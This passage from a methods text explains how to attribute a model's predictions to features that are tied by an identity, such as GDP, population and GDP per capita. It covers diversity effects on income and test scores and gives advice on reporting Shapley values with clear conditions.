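The framework also applies to diversity, which can't be measured by any single part. The usual approach regresses the outcome on a diversity index, but two groups with the same index can have very different compositions. Lundborg and Pfister instead move each group's composition towards equal shares. They tested this on artificial communities, which they built from census records so that diversity had a positive effect on income. The usual regression estimated the effect as −0.082, while their method estimated it as 0.233.

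They also compared the two approaches on 1,217 New York schools. A 0.1 increase in the diversity index went with a 0.108-point increase in English scores under the usual regression and a 0.035-point increase under theirs. No one knows the correct answer for the schools, so this result shows only that the methods disagree. Moving towards equal shares reduces whichever group is largest at each school, and that group can differ between schools. The effects are causal only under further assumptions about how the data arose.

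A stated rule may still be the wrong one. Bhaduri and colleagues object that shrinking the other parts in proportion would make every microbe in their example important, because increasing any of them reduces the share of the first. That result is misleading for a biologist looking for the microbe involved in the disease, but accurate for a doctor considering a treatment that adds another microbe and so dilutes the first.

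Lundborg and Pfister note that their approach extends to other constraints. In the country example, we might assume that population and GDP per capita rise by equal percentages whenever GDP grows, but we would still have to explain why GDP would grow that way.

### Reporting the result

An analyst can combine these remedies without claiming that any one choice is correct. For the example country, she first writes down the identity, g = n + r, and its source, the definition of GDP per capita. She then checks that the table satisfies the identity, because figures from different sources may not match exactly. If they don't, she decides which column to recalculate before explaining anything.

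Next, she asks whether the reader wants to know about the program or the country. For the program, she changes the inputs one at a time and reports which columns the program reads. For the country, she rewrites the model to use two columns and confirms that its predictions for real countries haven't changed.

She then reports the total for the group. The prediction is 4, which is 0.3 above average, and the three features together account for the whole 0.3. If the reader wants to know about a single feature, she says what changes, what stays fixed and what follows from the identity.

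| Feature doubled | Stays fixed | Follows from the identity | Change in prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | GDP per capita | GDP doubles | 0 |
| Population | GDP | GDP per capita halves | −0.3 |
| GDP | Population | GDP per capita doubles | +0.3 |
| GDP | GDP per capita | Population doubles | 0 |
| GDP per capita | Population | GDP doubles | +0.3 |
| GDP per capita | GDP | Population halves | +0.3 |

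The rows overlap. For example, doubling population at a fixed GDP per capita also doubles GDP, so the analyst could call the result the effect of either one. The effect of doubling GDP per capita is +0.3 in both of its rows, so she can report a single number. For GDP, she has to report both 0 and +0.3, with the condition for each, and add a row for any mixed case the reader considers realistic, such as growth that attracts migrants.

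If she also reports Shapley values, she names the two columns she used and the version she calculated. Instead of "GDP contributed −0.2", she writes "GDP contributed −0.2 in the marginal version, with population as the other input". She should add that GDP's contribution is 0 if the other input is GDP per capita.

The reader can often shorten the list. If the finance minister is considering an investment programme that won't affect migration or births, population stays fixed, and the analyst can tell her that doubling GDP would raise the prediction by 0.3.
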